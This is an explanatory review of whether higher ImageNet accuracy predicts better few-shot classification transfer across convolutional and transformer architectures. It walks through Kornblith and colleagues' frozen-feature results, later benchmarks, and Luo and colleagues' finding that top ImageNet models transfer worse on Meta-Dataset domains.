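# Does higher ImageNet accuracy predict better few-shot transfer across CNN and transformer architectures?

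## How ImageNet accuracy and few-shot transfer are measured

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one of a list of categories, such as "tabby cat" or "street sign". Since the early 2010s, researchers have mostly used neural networks for this task and ranked them by their accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. In few-shot classification, a system receives only a handful of labelled images from categories that were not in its training data, perhaps five pictures each of five mushroom species, and must then sort new pictures among those categories. People rarely train a network from scratch on so few images. They usually reuse one already trained on ImageNet, and the obvious candidate is the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy. Whether that is a good choice depends on how ImageNet accuracy correlates with few-shot accuracy, and the way each is measured affects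 the answer.

### ImageNet top-1 accuracy

The full ImageNet collection holds more than 14 million images, but "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always refers to accuracy on a smaller set used in an annual competition from 2012 onwards. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this set, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images (50 per class). The images are photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and each has a single label that crowd workers checked. Some classes are broad kinds of object, while 120 are individual dog breeds.

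ImageNet top-1 accuracy is the share of validation images for which the network's most likely predicted class is correct. The competition used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which counts a mistake only when the correct class is missing from the network's five most likely predictions. Simonyan and Zisserman define both measures in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). They ran most of their experiments on the validation images because the organisers withheld the test labels. This became common practice, so the same 50,000 images have both guided the design of new networks and supplied their final scores.

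According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error in the ImageNet classification contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the contest ended. That left little room for improvement, but top-1 accuracy still separates models. It ranges from 66.1% to 83.7% among the supervised networks listed in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2023).

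### Why a network for 1,000 classes is useful for others

An ImageNet classifier has two parts. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector, and a final linear layer turns that vector into 1,000 scores, one per class. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) lists feature vectors of 2,048 numbers for the network ResNet-50 and 1,024 for DenseNet-121. Training adjusts the backbone and the final layer together. To reuse the network, a researcher downloads a checkpoint (one published set of trained weights), removes the final layer and keeps the backbone.

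The final layer can't identify classes outside the 1,000, but the backbone may still produce useful features for them. Because the final layer is linear, it can separate classes only if the backbone makes their feature vectors linearly separable. Training therefore pushes the backbone to respond to edges, textures, parts and shapes that distinguish many classes, and some of these will also distinguish new ones. Donahue and colleagues proposed early on, in *DeCAF* (2013), that activations in the late hidden layers of such a network would work as features for other recognition tasks. They used the design that had won the 2012 competition, with a top-1 error of 40.7%.

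How well features transfer depends on the layer and on the new task. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top for the other half's classes. Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly, layer three lost a little accuracy, and layers four to seven lost more. In layers six and seven, most of the loss came from features that had specialised in the original classes. Transfer was even worse when one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones, although features from a distant task could still beat random ones.

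These experiments used only ImageNet photographs, with hundreds of thousands of training images for the new task, so they provide little direct evidence about learning to recognize a teapot from five sketches. But few-shot methods usually take their feature vector from the end of the backbone, where Yosinski and colleagues found that features were most tied to the original classes. A network could therefore improve on ImageNet by getting better at distinctions that don't help on other tasks.

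### The few-shot task

An N-way K-shot task has N new classes and K labelled examples of each. The labelled images form the support set, which is used to fit a new classifier. Other images from the same classes form the query set, and the score is the share of query images that the classifier gets right. A 5-way 5-shot task has 25 support images, and random guessing would score 20%.

Accuracy on one such task is noisy because a few unusual support images can distort it, so researchers average over many randomly drawn tasks. Luo and colleagues draw 2,000 per dataset in their main comparison, which gives the average across datasets a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points.

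The format of the tasks matters as much as their number. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) varies the number of classes, usually between 5 and 50, and allows up to 500 support images, spread unevenly across the classes. Its best method reaches 42.0% on mushroom photographs. Luo and colleagues report 74.0% on the same collection for ResNet-18, a small, older network. Their tasks have only five classes, which presumably explains much of the gap, so the two numbers are almost useless for comparing the networks.

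### The nearest-centroid classifier

Something still has to turn the support set into a classifier. Any procedure for doing so is an adaptation method, and the simplest in wide use is the nearest-centroid classifier. It averages the support features of each class and gives a query the class whose average is closest. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, built their method on this rule. Write $f(x)$ for the feature vector of image $x$, and $S_k$ for the support images of class $k$. The centroid of the class is

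$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i)$$

and the predicted class of a query $x$ is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_k \; \lVert f(x) - c_k \rVert^2 .$$

Suppose a backbone produces two-dimensional feature vectors for a 2-way 2-shot task. The two support images of class A have features (0, 2) and (4, 2), so their centroid is (2, 2). The two support images of class B have features (6, 1) and (6, 5), so their centroid is (6, 3). A query image has features (5, 3). Its squared distance is 3² + 1² = 10 to A's centroid and 1² + 0² = 1 to B's, so the rule assigns the query to class B.

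The support image closest to this query is an A, the one at (4, 2), at a squared distance of 2. A rule that copied the label of the nearest image would have labeled the query A. Averaging makes the result depend less on one stray example. With K = 1 there is nothing to average, so the two rules give the same label. *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-shot Learning* (2020) compares the centroid rule with two rules that use individual support images, and finds the centroid the most effective.

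Snell and colleagues also show that the rule is a linear classifier in disguise. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$-\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2 = -\lVert f(x)\rVert^2 + 2c_k^\top f(x) - \lVert c_k\rVert^2 .$$

The term $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so it does not affect the comparison. Each class then has a score with weights $2c_k$ and offset $-\lVert c_k\rVert^2$. In the example, the scores are 24 for A and 33 for B, and the border between the classes is a straight line halfway between the centroids. Because this border cannot curve around a badly shaped cluster, the rule works well only if the backbone has already separated the classes well.

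Snell and colleagues trained their backbones on a long series of practice few-shot tasks. Wang, Chao and colleagues (2019) showed in *SimpleShot* that this is unnecessary. They trained ordinary classifiers and applied the centroid rule to their features, which matched or beat many elaborate methods as long as the features were rescaled first. On five-way one-shot tasks from miniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, their ResNet-18 scored 56.1% with raw features. Scaling every vector to length one raised this to 60.2%, and subtracting the average training feature before scaling raised it to 62.9%. How the features are processed can therefore change measured accuracy by nearly seven points with the same backbone. Luo and colleagues normalize the features of every model they compare, because some of the models had trained on normalized features and the comparison would otherwise be unfair.

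The centroid rule has a practical advantage for comparing backbones because it leaves their weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning, the main alternative, updates them on the support set.

### Meta-Dataset and its domains

Few-shot researchers long relied on tasks whose new classes came from the same collection as the training classes. Triantafillou and colleagues assembled Meta-Dataset to change this, combining ten existing image datasets: ImageNet, Omniglot, Aircraft, Birds, Textures, Quick Draw, Fungi, VGG Flower, Traffic Signs and MSCOCO (everyday objects cropped from larger photographs). All the classes in a task come from one dataset. Four of the datasets are especially useful here because they differ from ImageNet in distinct ways.

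Omniglot consists of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 images of each character, each drawn by a different person. The images are plain strokes on an empty background, without colour, texture or lighting. A model has to tell the characters apart by the arrangement of a few lines, so most of what a backbone has learned about fur and foliage is irrelevant.

Quick Draw contains 50 million black-and-white doodles in 345 categories, made by players of an online drawing game. These images too lack the colour and texture of ImageNet photographs, but many of the categories are familiar objects that also occur in ImageNet.

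Fungi, by contrast, contains roughly 100,000 ordinary photographs of wild mushrooms, similar in style to ImageNet's images. It is difficult because its classes are nearly 1,500 species, while ImageNet has only a handful of categories for fungi. Telling two species apart may depend on the gills or the shade of a cap.

Traffic Signs has 50,000 images of German road signs in 43 classes. These are also camera images, but they are close crops of flat, printed designs, and two classes may differ only in the number inside a red circle. ImageNet has a class for street signs in general, and a network can do well on that class without distinguishing one type of sign from another.

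"Far from ImageNet" can thus refer to how the images look or to the distinctions between classes, and a dataset can be far in one sense but not the other. Luo and colleagues measure the shift between training and test tasks by comparing how much weight different features should get in each. Among the nine datasets other than ImageNet, Traffic Signs has the largest shift (0.150) and Fungi the smallest (0.080). Omniglot (0.116) and Birds (0.117) score almost the same, although bird photographs resemble ImageNet's images and handwritten letters do not.

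Triantafillou and colleagues found early evidence that a dataset's distance from ImageNet affects transfer. They trained few-shot methods either from scratch or from ImageNet-pretrained weights. Pretraining tended to help on natural photographs, including Fungi and Birds, and to hurt on Omniglot and Quick Draw. They kept training the networks after loading the pretrained weights, so we can't tell from this result how a frozen backbone would behave.

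In the original benchmark, Triantafillou and colleagues used 712 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for training and 130 for testing. Public checkpoints have normally been trained on all 1,000, so no ImageNet class is new to them. Luo and colleagues therefore exclude ImageNet and average over the other nine datasets. In their results, ResNet-18 scores 96.8% on few-shot tasks built from ImageNet's validation images but averages 79.3% on the other datasets.

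### The model families

A model family is a group of backbones that share a design and differ mainly in size. The comparison covers eight families, each made up of either convolutional networks (CNNs) or transformers. CNNs apply the same small filters at every position in the image, so each output depends on a neighbourhood of pixels. Transformers cut the image into patches, represent each patch as a vector, and use attention to update each vector with a weighted mixture of other patches' vectors. They compute the weights from the contents of the patches.

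VGG (2014) is a plain stack of small convolutions, with up to 19 trainable layers. ResNet (2015) uses shortcuts to add each block's input to its output, which made it possible to train networks with 152 layers. DenseNet (2016) feeds each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. MobileNet (2017, with later versions) splits convolutions into steps that need less computation, so that the network can run on a phone. RegNet (2020) came from a systematic search for simple rules about how wide and deep a convolutional network should be.

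ViT, the Vision Transformer (2020), lets every image patch attend to every other patch. Swin (2021) restricts attention to small windows and shifts the windows between layers, which restores some of the locality of a CNN. ConvNeXt (2022) is a CNN that modifies a ResNet with layout and training choices taken from transformers.

| Family | First released | Main operation | Checkpoints listed by Luo and colleagues | Their ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
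|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 2014 | convolution | 8 | 68.0–73.3% |
| ResNet | 2015 | convolution | 5 | 68.6–77.7% |
| DenseNet | 2016 | convolution | 4 | 73.6–76.4% |
| MobileNet | 2017 | convolution | 3 | 66.1–72.9% |
| RegNet | 2020 | convolution | 6 | 71.5–79.8% |
| ViT | 2020 | attention | 2 | 79.5–80.7% |
| Swin | 2021 | attention | 3 | 80.7–83.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 2022 | convolution | 4 | 81.7–83.7% |

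Every checkpoint above 80% is a ViT, Swin or ConvNeXt model. Comparing the top of this ranking with the middle therefore also means comparing newer designs and training methods with older ones. ConvNeXt is useful here because it is the only convolutional family among the highest scorers.

### Correlation and log odds

With an ImageNet accuracy $x_i$ and a few-shot accuracy $y_i$ for each model, the standard summary is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

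$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, -1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear trend. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the models' ranks on each test. It measures whether models that do better on one test also do better on the other, even if the relationship isn't linear. Someone who only wants to pick the best checkpoint may care more about ranks. Kornblith and colleagues report both and prefer Pearson's because, they argue, it depends less on which networks are in the study.

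Raw percentages cause trouble near the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 51% barely changes anything, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of all remaining errors. Kornblith and colleagues therefore convert each accuracy $p$ into log odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At 50% accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 1 to 1, and at 51% they are 1.04 to 1, a rise of 0.04 in log odds. At 98% they are 49 to 1, and at 99% they are 99 to 1, a rise of 0.70 in log odds, which is about 17 times as large.

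This affects few-shot results because the datasets differ so much in difficulty. Luo and colleagues report that ResNet-18 scores 92.7% on Omniglot and 59.2% on Aircraft. One more percentage point would raise the odds of a correct answer by 17% on Omniglot and by 4% on Aircraft. Kornblith and colleagues average log odds over datasets, whereas Luo and colleagues tabulate plain averages of percentages, so the two groups' averages weight easy and hard datasets differently.

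Even on the right scale, a single correlation can mislead. Suppose there are two families of three models each. The first has ImageNet accuracies of 70, 72 and 74% and few-shot accuracies of 80, 79 and 78%. The second has ImageNet accuracies of 80, 82 and 84% and few-shot accuracies of 86, 85 and 84%. Within each family the correlation is exactly -1, so switching to a model with higher ImageNet accuracy always lowers few-shot accuracy. Across all six models, however, r is 0.84, because the second family is better on both measures. A correlation can also miss a close relationship. If few-shot accuracy rises with ImageNet accuracy and then falls symmetrically, r is zero.

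The choice of models also determines how much weight each architecture gets. VGG supplies 8 of the 35 checkpoints in the table above and ViT supplies 2, but the VGG checkpoints are too similar to count as eight independent pieces of evidence.

Correlations can differ widely between the datasets that a pooled figure combines. When Kornblith and colleagues trained 16 architectures from scratch on each of 12 datasets, the overall correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.55, but it was 0.29 for the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples and 0.86 for the larger ones. The origin of the weights mattered even more. When the researchers used frozen ImageNet-pretrained backbones, the correlation was 0.99 for networks they had all trained in the same way and 0.37 for public checkpoints of the same 16 networks. With only 16 models, a correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value anywhere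 from about -0.15 to 0.73.

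## The case that better ImageNet models transfer better

If one architecture classifies ImageNet images more accurately than another after training on the same images, it is presumably better at extracting information from pictures in general. Progress on ImageNet should then improve performance on tasks that the designers never considered.

Having a better ImageNet model seems to matter most in few-shot learning. Five images per class are too few to fix weak features, so the classifier depends heavily on what the backbone already provides. In *An empirical study of pretrained representations for few-shot classification*, Ramalho, Sousbie and Peluchetti (2019) start from the same intuition, that any few-shot method will have an easier task if the backbone's features separate the new classes well.

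Researchers still rely on the assumption that better ImageNet models transfer better. *ViT-5* (2026) introduces an updated vision transformer whose large version reaches 86.0% top-1 accuracy, against 85.4% for the best earlier ViT, and presents its ImageNet gains as strong evidence of better representations in general. *Beyond MACs* (2026) also fine-tunes its new design, LowFormer, on three other datasets, of pets, flowers and cars, where it mostly beats its competitors. However, all three datasets are close to ImageNet's own photographs, and the tasks are not few-shot.

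### Sixteen networks with one training recipe

The best evidence that better ImageNet models transfer better comes from a study by Kornblith and colleagues, posted in 2018 and presented at the CVPR conference in 2019. They compared 16 convolutional networks: three ResNets, three DenseNets, three MobileNets, five Inception networks (which apply filters of several sizes side by side) and two NASNets (which were found by automated search). They retrained all 16 with the same recipe, leaving out several regularizers used in some of the original training runs. ImageNet top-1 accuracy ranged from 71.6% for MobileNet v2 to 80.8% for NASNet-A Large.

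Kornblith and colleagues then tested the networks on 12 datasets with 2,040 to 75,750 training images each. Most cover everyday objects or finer distinctions within one category, such as birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers or food. One consists of textures and another of scenes. They used each network in three ways to answer different questions.

In the first, they froze the backbone and trained only a linear classifier, logistic regression, on its features. Every network got the same classifier, so differences in accuracy had to come from the features. The correlation and rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average transfer accuracy were both 0.99. Replacing logistic regression with a support vector machine, another linear classifier, did not change the findings.

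This setting is the closest of the three to few-shot learning with a nearest-centroid classifier, which also leaves the backbone alone and draws linear borders. Scores for seven of the 16 networks show the pattern:

| Network | ImageNet top-1 | Food | Birds | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v2 | 71.6% | 68.4% | 46.3% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.6% | 72.0% | 51.9% | 74.8% | 93.3% |
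| ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 74.1% | 52.2% | 74.9% | 93.2% |
| DenseNet-201 | 77.1% | 73.2% | 54.2% | 73.2% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.3% | 75.8% | 55.7% | 75.0% | 93.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 80.3% | 78.6% | 62.3% | 74.7% | 94.9% |
| NASNet-A Large | 80.8% | 76.9% | 62.8% | 74.5% | 93.8% |

The gains are large as well as consistent. Inception-ResNet v2 beats MobileNet v2 on all 12 transfer datasets. Its odds of a correct answer are 62% higher on ImageNet and about 64% higher on the transfer datasets, averaged in log odds.

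But the 0.99 correlation is for the average over 12 datasets, and averaging cancels out much of the variation. Calculated from the published percentages, the correlation across the 16 networks is 0.96 for food, 0.78 for textures and 0.75 for flowers. On textures, DenseNet-121 beats DenseNet-201 by 1.6 points despite its lower ImageNet accuracy. Flower scores all lie between 91.7% and 94.9%, so chance differences may explain some of the weaker correlation there. Even so, someone choosing a backbone for one dataset should expect a weaker correlation than 0.99.

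In the second setting, Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset. This tests the pretrained weights as a starting point, since training can change features that don't suit the new task. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer accuracy was 0.96. Fine-tuning beat logistic regression in 179 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, but the networks ranked in largely the same order.

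In the third setting, networks were trained from scratch, so any correlation had to come from their design. The correlation was only 0.55, and it was weakest on the small datasets. Kornblith and colleagues suggest that ImageNet accuracy reflects both a network's capacity and its inductive bias, the assumptions about images built into its design. Inductive bias may matter more than capacity when there is little training data, so ImageNet accuracy, which reflects both, would be a weaker predictor of performance.

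ImageNet pretraining added surprisingly little on cars and aircraft. Inception v4 scored 93.3% on cars after fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch. Better architectures still did better on these datasets, which supports the idea that good architectures are good in general. This is weaker evidence for few-shot learning than it seems, because training from scratch used thousands of images. That isn't an option with 25 support images, so both the pretrained weights and the architecture need to transfer.

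Kornblith and colleagues also matched or beat the best published results on half of the 12 datasets by fine-tuning strong ImageNet networks with no special transfer technique. On the scene dataset, Inception v4 pretrained on ImageNet beat the best single networks that other researchers had pretrained on a large collection of scenes, so a better network made up for less suitable training images.

This evidence is limited in scope. The study predates vision transformers, and its datasets contain no sketches, handwritten characters or traffic signs. The correlation of 0.99 depended on training the models with the same recipe. None of the main experiments was few-shot, since even the smallest dataset had 20 training images for each of 102 flower species.

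The researchers ran one experiment with less data, training on subsets with different numbers of images per class. With 47 to 800 images in total, logistic regression on frozen features matched or beat fine-tuning. However, they used only Inception v4, so the experiment doesn't show whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy stay ahead when images are scarce. They also chose the training settings with a large validation set, which a real few-shot learner would not have.

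### Later benchmarks that include transformers

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest later comparison, with more than 1,500 training runs. It tested public checkpoints of ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT, SwinV2 (a revised Swin) and other backbones on classification, object detection, segmentation and image retrieval. A backbone that did well on one kind of task usually did well on the others, with rank correlations typically above 0.8. The best overall were a ConvNeXt, a SwinV2 and a ViT trained with CLIP, which matches images to captions.

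The two leading backbones had an advantage because they were pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, ImageNet-21k. But ConvNeXt and SwinV2 also came first and second among small backbones when both were pretrained on only 1,000 ImageNet classes. Both families are near the top of the ImageNet ranking, so this result fits the view that the ranking reflects general quality.

This is only indirect evidence that ImageNet accuracy predicts few-shot transfer, though. The correlations of 0.8 are between kinds of task, and ImageNet is one of the six classification datasets. Most of the others contain ordinary photographs, although Goldblum and colleagues also included satellite images and chest X-rays. Some of their fine-tuning runs used only 1% of the training data. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, that leaves five images per class, which is close to a 100-way 5-shot task.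 But they pooled these runs with runs on the full data, so their overall ranking doesn't isolate performance with few examples.

Jeevan and Sethi (2024), in *Which Backbone to Use*, fine-tuned 11 small backbones on 20 datasets, including medical images, galaxies, satellite images and plants. The three best overall were convolutional networks: ConvNeXt-Tiny (82.5% on ImageNet), RegNetY-3.2GF (82.0%) and EfficientNetV2-S (84.2%). All three are among the top four of the 11 on ImageNet. The other is SwinV2-Tiny (82.1%), which is attention-based, and they found that attention-based backbones tended to do poorly when there was little data for fine-tuning.

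The clearest exception among the convolutional networks was WaveMix, which uses wavelets to mix information across an image. Its ImageNet accuracy of 75.3% was the second lowest of the 11, yet it came first on medical images and galaxies, which are among the domains least like ImageNet. None of the tasks was few-shot, since even the smallest training set had nearly 1,300 images for two classes.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2021) relied on the link between ImageNet accuracy and transfer in a narrower comparison, *ConvNets vs. Transformers*. To compare the two kinds of network fairly, they chose two wide ResNets, two ViTs and a Swin with ImageNet accuracies between 84.0% and 85.4%, assuming they would transfer about equally well. But the transformers did better on 13 of 15 evaluations, including flowers, birds, indoor scenes, paintings and chest X-rays. On paintings, ViT-B/16, which had the lowest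 ImageNet accuracy of the five, scored 67.4%, while the ResNet with the highest ImageNet accuracy scored 66.4%.

Within each family, Zhou and colleagues' results agree better with the ImageNet ranking, with the larger model usually beating the smaller one among both the ResNets and the ViTs. The models' ImageNet accuracies span only 1.4 points, too narrow a range to test the overall link with transfer, but the comparison shows that equal ImageNet accuracy doesn't guarantee equal transfer across families. The paintings and X-rays look very different from ImageNet images, but the networks again trained on full datasets rather than a few images per class.

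More recently, in *BioBench*, Stevens (2025) tested 46 checkpoints on nine ecology tasks. The images include photographs of fungi, microscope images of plankton and drone footage of animals, so several tasks are far from ImageNet. Stevens froze the backbones and trained a simple classifier on their features, as in the first setting of Kornblith and colleagues. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in average score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. The rank correlation was 0.55 over all checkpoints and 0.42 among those with ImageNet accuracy above 75%.

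Stevens reads these numbers as a reason to stop using ImageNet as a guide for scientific images, but they also show a clear positive relationship even in unusual domains. The drop to 0.42 is weak evidence that this relationship breaks down among the models with the highest ImageNet accuracy. Comparing only models with similar ImageNet accuracy tends to lower a correlation even if the underlying relationship is unchanged, and the margin of error for the 0.42 figure runs from 0.15 to 0.65.

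The checkpoints also differed in their training images and methods, which can outweigh their other differences. On the fungi task, a ViT trained on pictures of living things scored 41.6, despite an ImageNet accuracy of only 45.3%. SigLIP 2, a general image-and-text model with an ImageNet accuracy of 88.9%, scored 39.0. This comparison is weak evidence about architecture, because the ViT's training pictures were far more relevant to the task. The tasks also weren't few-shot, as the classifiers learned from large labelled datasets.

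### The few-shot evidence

Ramalho and colleagues tested few-shot transfer directly soon after the original study. They took seven pretrained convolutional networks and built tasks from 14 datasets, mostly with 10 classes and between 1 and 20 examples of each. On birds, cars and flowers, the networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better. The best network was also trained on 950 million Instagram images, so the networks differed in training data as well as architecture.

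The pattern changed on Omniglot, textures, handwritten digits and photographed house numbers, where accuracy fell and networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause mistakes) did better than ordinary ones. Ramalho and colleagues report no correlation with ImageNet accuracy. Each score averages only 25 tasks, so small differences between networks mean little. Still, the study supports the link for few-shot tasks on natural photographs and gives a reason to doubt it elsewhere.

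Dumoulin and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark*, fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNets of different sizes on each support set in Meta-Dataset. Larger networks did better on average, which is consistent with the view that better ImageNet models transfer better, since larger ResNets normally have higher ImageNet accuracy. But the advantage again varied by dataset. It did not extend to Omniglot or Quick Draw, and Traffic Signs showed no clear trend with size.

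*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) covers by far the largest set of models, with 491 public checkpoints including ResNet, DenseNet, RegNet, VGG, MobileNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin models. It mainly examines whether models that judge similarity as people do learn better from few examples, but an appendix gives the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy with one example per class. The correlation was 0.68 on small colour photographs (the appendix names CIFAR-10, while the main text describes CIFAR-100), 0.10 on greyscale pictures of clothing and 0.07 on handwritten digits.

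The first of these figures is good evidence for the link. It covers both CNNs and transformers, the task is few-shot, and the relationship holds across public checkpoints trained with many different recipes. The other two are hard to dismiss. Accuracy from a single example per class is noisy, which pushes correlations towards zero, but the same was true for the colour photographs. Handwritten digits are also the closest of the three to Omniglot's characters. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that larger Swin models did better on few-shot tasks but deeper ResNets did not, so even on photographs the link may not hold within every model family.

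### What the view predicts for distant domains

Luo and colleagues accept that the ImageNet accuracy of supervised models usually predicts their performance on other demanding vision tasks. They point out that if the same were true of few-shot classification, people could improve their results on Meta-Dataset simply by waiting for better ImageNet models.

The frozen-feature results of Kornblith and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the gain to expect. ResNet-18 has an ImageNet accuracy of about 69%, and the best ConvNeXt in the comparison by Luo and colleagues has 83.7%, so the ConvNeXt's odds of a correct answer are about 2.3 times as high. If its few-shot odds were higher by the same factor, it would average about 90%, compared with 79.3% for ResNet-18. If only half of the gain in log odds carried over, it would average about 85%. Few-shot tasks differ enough from full datasets that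 these figures are only a guide, but a ConvNeXt that scored no better than ResNet-18 would be strong evidence against the view that better ImageNet models transfer better.

The link between ImageNet accuracy and few-shot transfer should also appear within model families. ResNet-152 should transfer better than ResNet-18, and DenseNet-201 better than DenseNet-121. If newer families transfer better than older ones, but larger models don't transfer better than smaller ones in the same family, ImageNet accuracy may only be a proxy for something else that the newer families share.

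In the strongest form of this view, better general features ought to help in every domain, so the correlation should be clearly positive on Fungi, Traffic Signs, Quick Draw and Omniglot. On a more cautious version, the correlation would be clear on Fungi, whose photographs resemble ImageNet's, and weaker on signs, doodles and characters. The earlier few-shot results already fit the cautious version better. If the correlation on the last three turned out to be zero or negative, ImageNet accuracy could still help someone choose a backbone for identifying mushrooms, but not for reading an unfamiliar alphabet.

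## The case that ImageNet gains do not carry over to few-shot tasks

In the 2023 comparison by Luo and colleagues, the best ConvNeXt averages 76.6% on few-shot tasks outside ImageNet, below ResNet-18's 79.3%. They conclude that ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of few-shot accuracy for supervised models, and that recent progress has "overfit" to ImageNet.

### The 2023 experiment

Luo and colleagues tested 36 supervised checkpoints and reported scores for 35 of them. The checkpoints all come from the PyTorch library, a standard collection of published weights, and cover the eight families introduced earlier. The researchers used a nearest-centroid classifier on the frozen backbones. This classifier has no learning rate or training length to tune, so tuning could not favor any backbone.

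The tasks in this experiment were almost certainly 5-way 5-shot, although the paper does not restate the number of classes and examples. ResNet-50 averages 79.3% here, close to the 79.0% it averages on 5-way 5-shot tasks in another experiment with the same kind of classifier and the same nine domains. On 5-way 1-shot tasks in that other experiment, it averages 62.9%.

On Aircraft, Birds, Textures, Fungi and VGG Flower, few-shot error falls as ImageNet error falls, but rises again once ImageNet error drops below about 23% (77% top-1 accuracy). Luo and colleagues see no clear relationship between the two errors on Quick Draw, Traffic Signs and Omniglot. They do not discuss the ninth dataset, MSCOCO, separately. Its everyday objects overlap with ImageNet's classes, and Swin-B, one of the best ImageNet models, scores highest on it.

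Fungi is one of the datasets on which the best ImageNet models do worse. This contradicts even the cautious version of the opposing view, which holds that there should be a clear link between ImageNet accuracy and few-shot accuracy on Fungi.

The gap between ResNet-18 and the largest ConvNeXt is several times the margin of error, but the shape of the relationship is less certain. Luo and colleagues judged it from scatter plots and did not report a correlation coefficient or fitted curve for the supervised models. "No clear relationship" on three datasets therefore means that none is obvious in the plots, and a moderate correlation is still possible.

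They also describe 23% error as the best ImageNet performance of 2017, with DenseNet as an example. The turning point is better read as a level of ImageNet accuracy than as a date, because models on either side of it appeared both before and after 2017. The study that Kornblith and colleagues posted in 2018 already included a network with 80.8% accuracy (19.2% error), and the supervised model with the highest few-shot average in Luo and colleagues' study is a RegNet, a design from 2020.

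### What "overfit" means here

Luo and colleagues claim that the changes that raised ImageNet accuracy in recent years did not improve few-shot classification, and may have harmed it. This use of "overfitting" differs from the usual one, in which a model fits its training images so closely that it does worse on new ones, because ImageNet accuracy is already measured on images outside the training set.

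Two things could stop ImageNet gains from carrying over to few-shot tasks. Researchers choose designs by their scores on the same validation images, so they may have kept some that suit those images by luck. The gains would then be partly illusory, and few-shot accuracy would level off while ImageNet accuracy kept rising. Alternatively, the gains may be real but specialised. A backbone could get better at separating ImageNet's 1,000 classes by discarding details that those classes don't need, such as the shape of a mushroom's gills, and few-shot accuracy could then fall.

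The decline on five datasets and the scores on few-shot tasks built from ImageNet's own validation images both fit specialisation better. Those scores rise from 96.8% for ResNet-18 to 99.0% for the largest ConvNeXt. The nearest-centroid classifier can use ConvNeXt's features when the backbone has trained on the classes, but it does worse when the classes are new.

Specialisation would also fit Yosinski and colleagues' finding that a network's last layers are the most tied to its original classes. But specialisation describes the problem without explaining its cause, which could be the newer architectures, the way people train them, or the class labels. Luo and colleagues give a reason to suspect the labels, since they find that few-shot accuracy does rise with ImageNet accuracy among backbones trained without labels.

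### Similar results with thousands of training images

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) found that ImageNet gains can also fail to carry over when training images are plentiful. The datasets in Kornblith's 2018 study all came from the web, often through searches on Flickr or Google. The 2023 study used six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as monitoring wildlife or diagnosing disease.

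Fang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 architectures on each dataset, searching extensively for good training settings. The models included ResNets, a DenseNet, a ConvNeXt and three vision transformers, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%. Across all 19, performance appeared to rise with ImageNet accuracy, but most of that trend disappeared when they left out models below 70%, such as AlexNet. The table gives the results for the remaining models, scored from 0 to 100.

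| Dataset | Training images | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 14,071 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Eye disease in retinal photographs | 2,930 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 46,372 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 17,118 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 21,600 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

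The slope is the expected gain on the new task for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy. It is about 0.05 or less on four of the six datasets, so a model that is ten points better on ImageNet is expected to gain only about half a point or less on those tasks. The slopes are stronger evidence than the correlations because leaving out the weaker models does not systematically flatten a slope.

The slope for the satellite images is probably flat because the task is too easy to separate good models from better ones, since every model above 60% on ImageNet scores more than 98.5%. That does not explain the flat slope for the retinal photographs. Fang and colleagues improved their scores on these by varying the colour and geometry of the training images more, while switching to a better ImageNet architecture did little. With extra training data, larger images and more augmentation, ResNet-50 did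 as well as Inception-ResNet v2 and slightly better than ResNet-152, and all three remained well below the winning entry in the competition that supplied the data.

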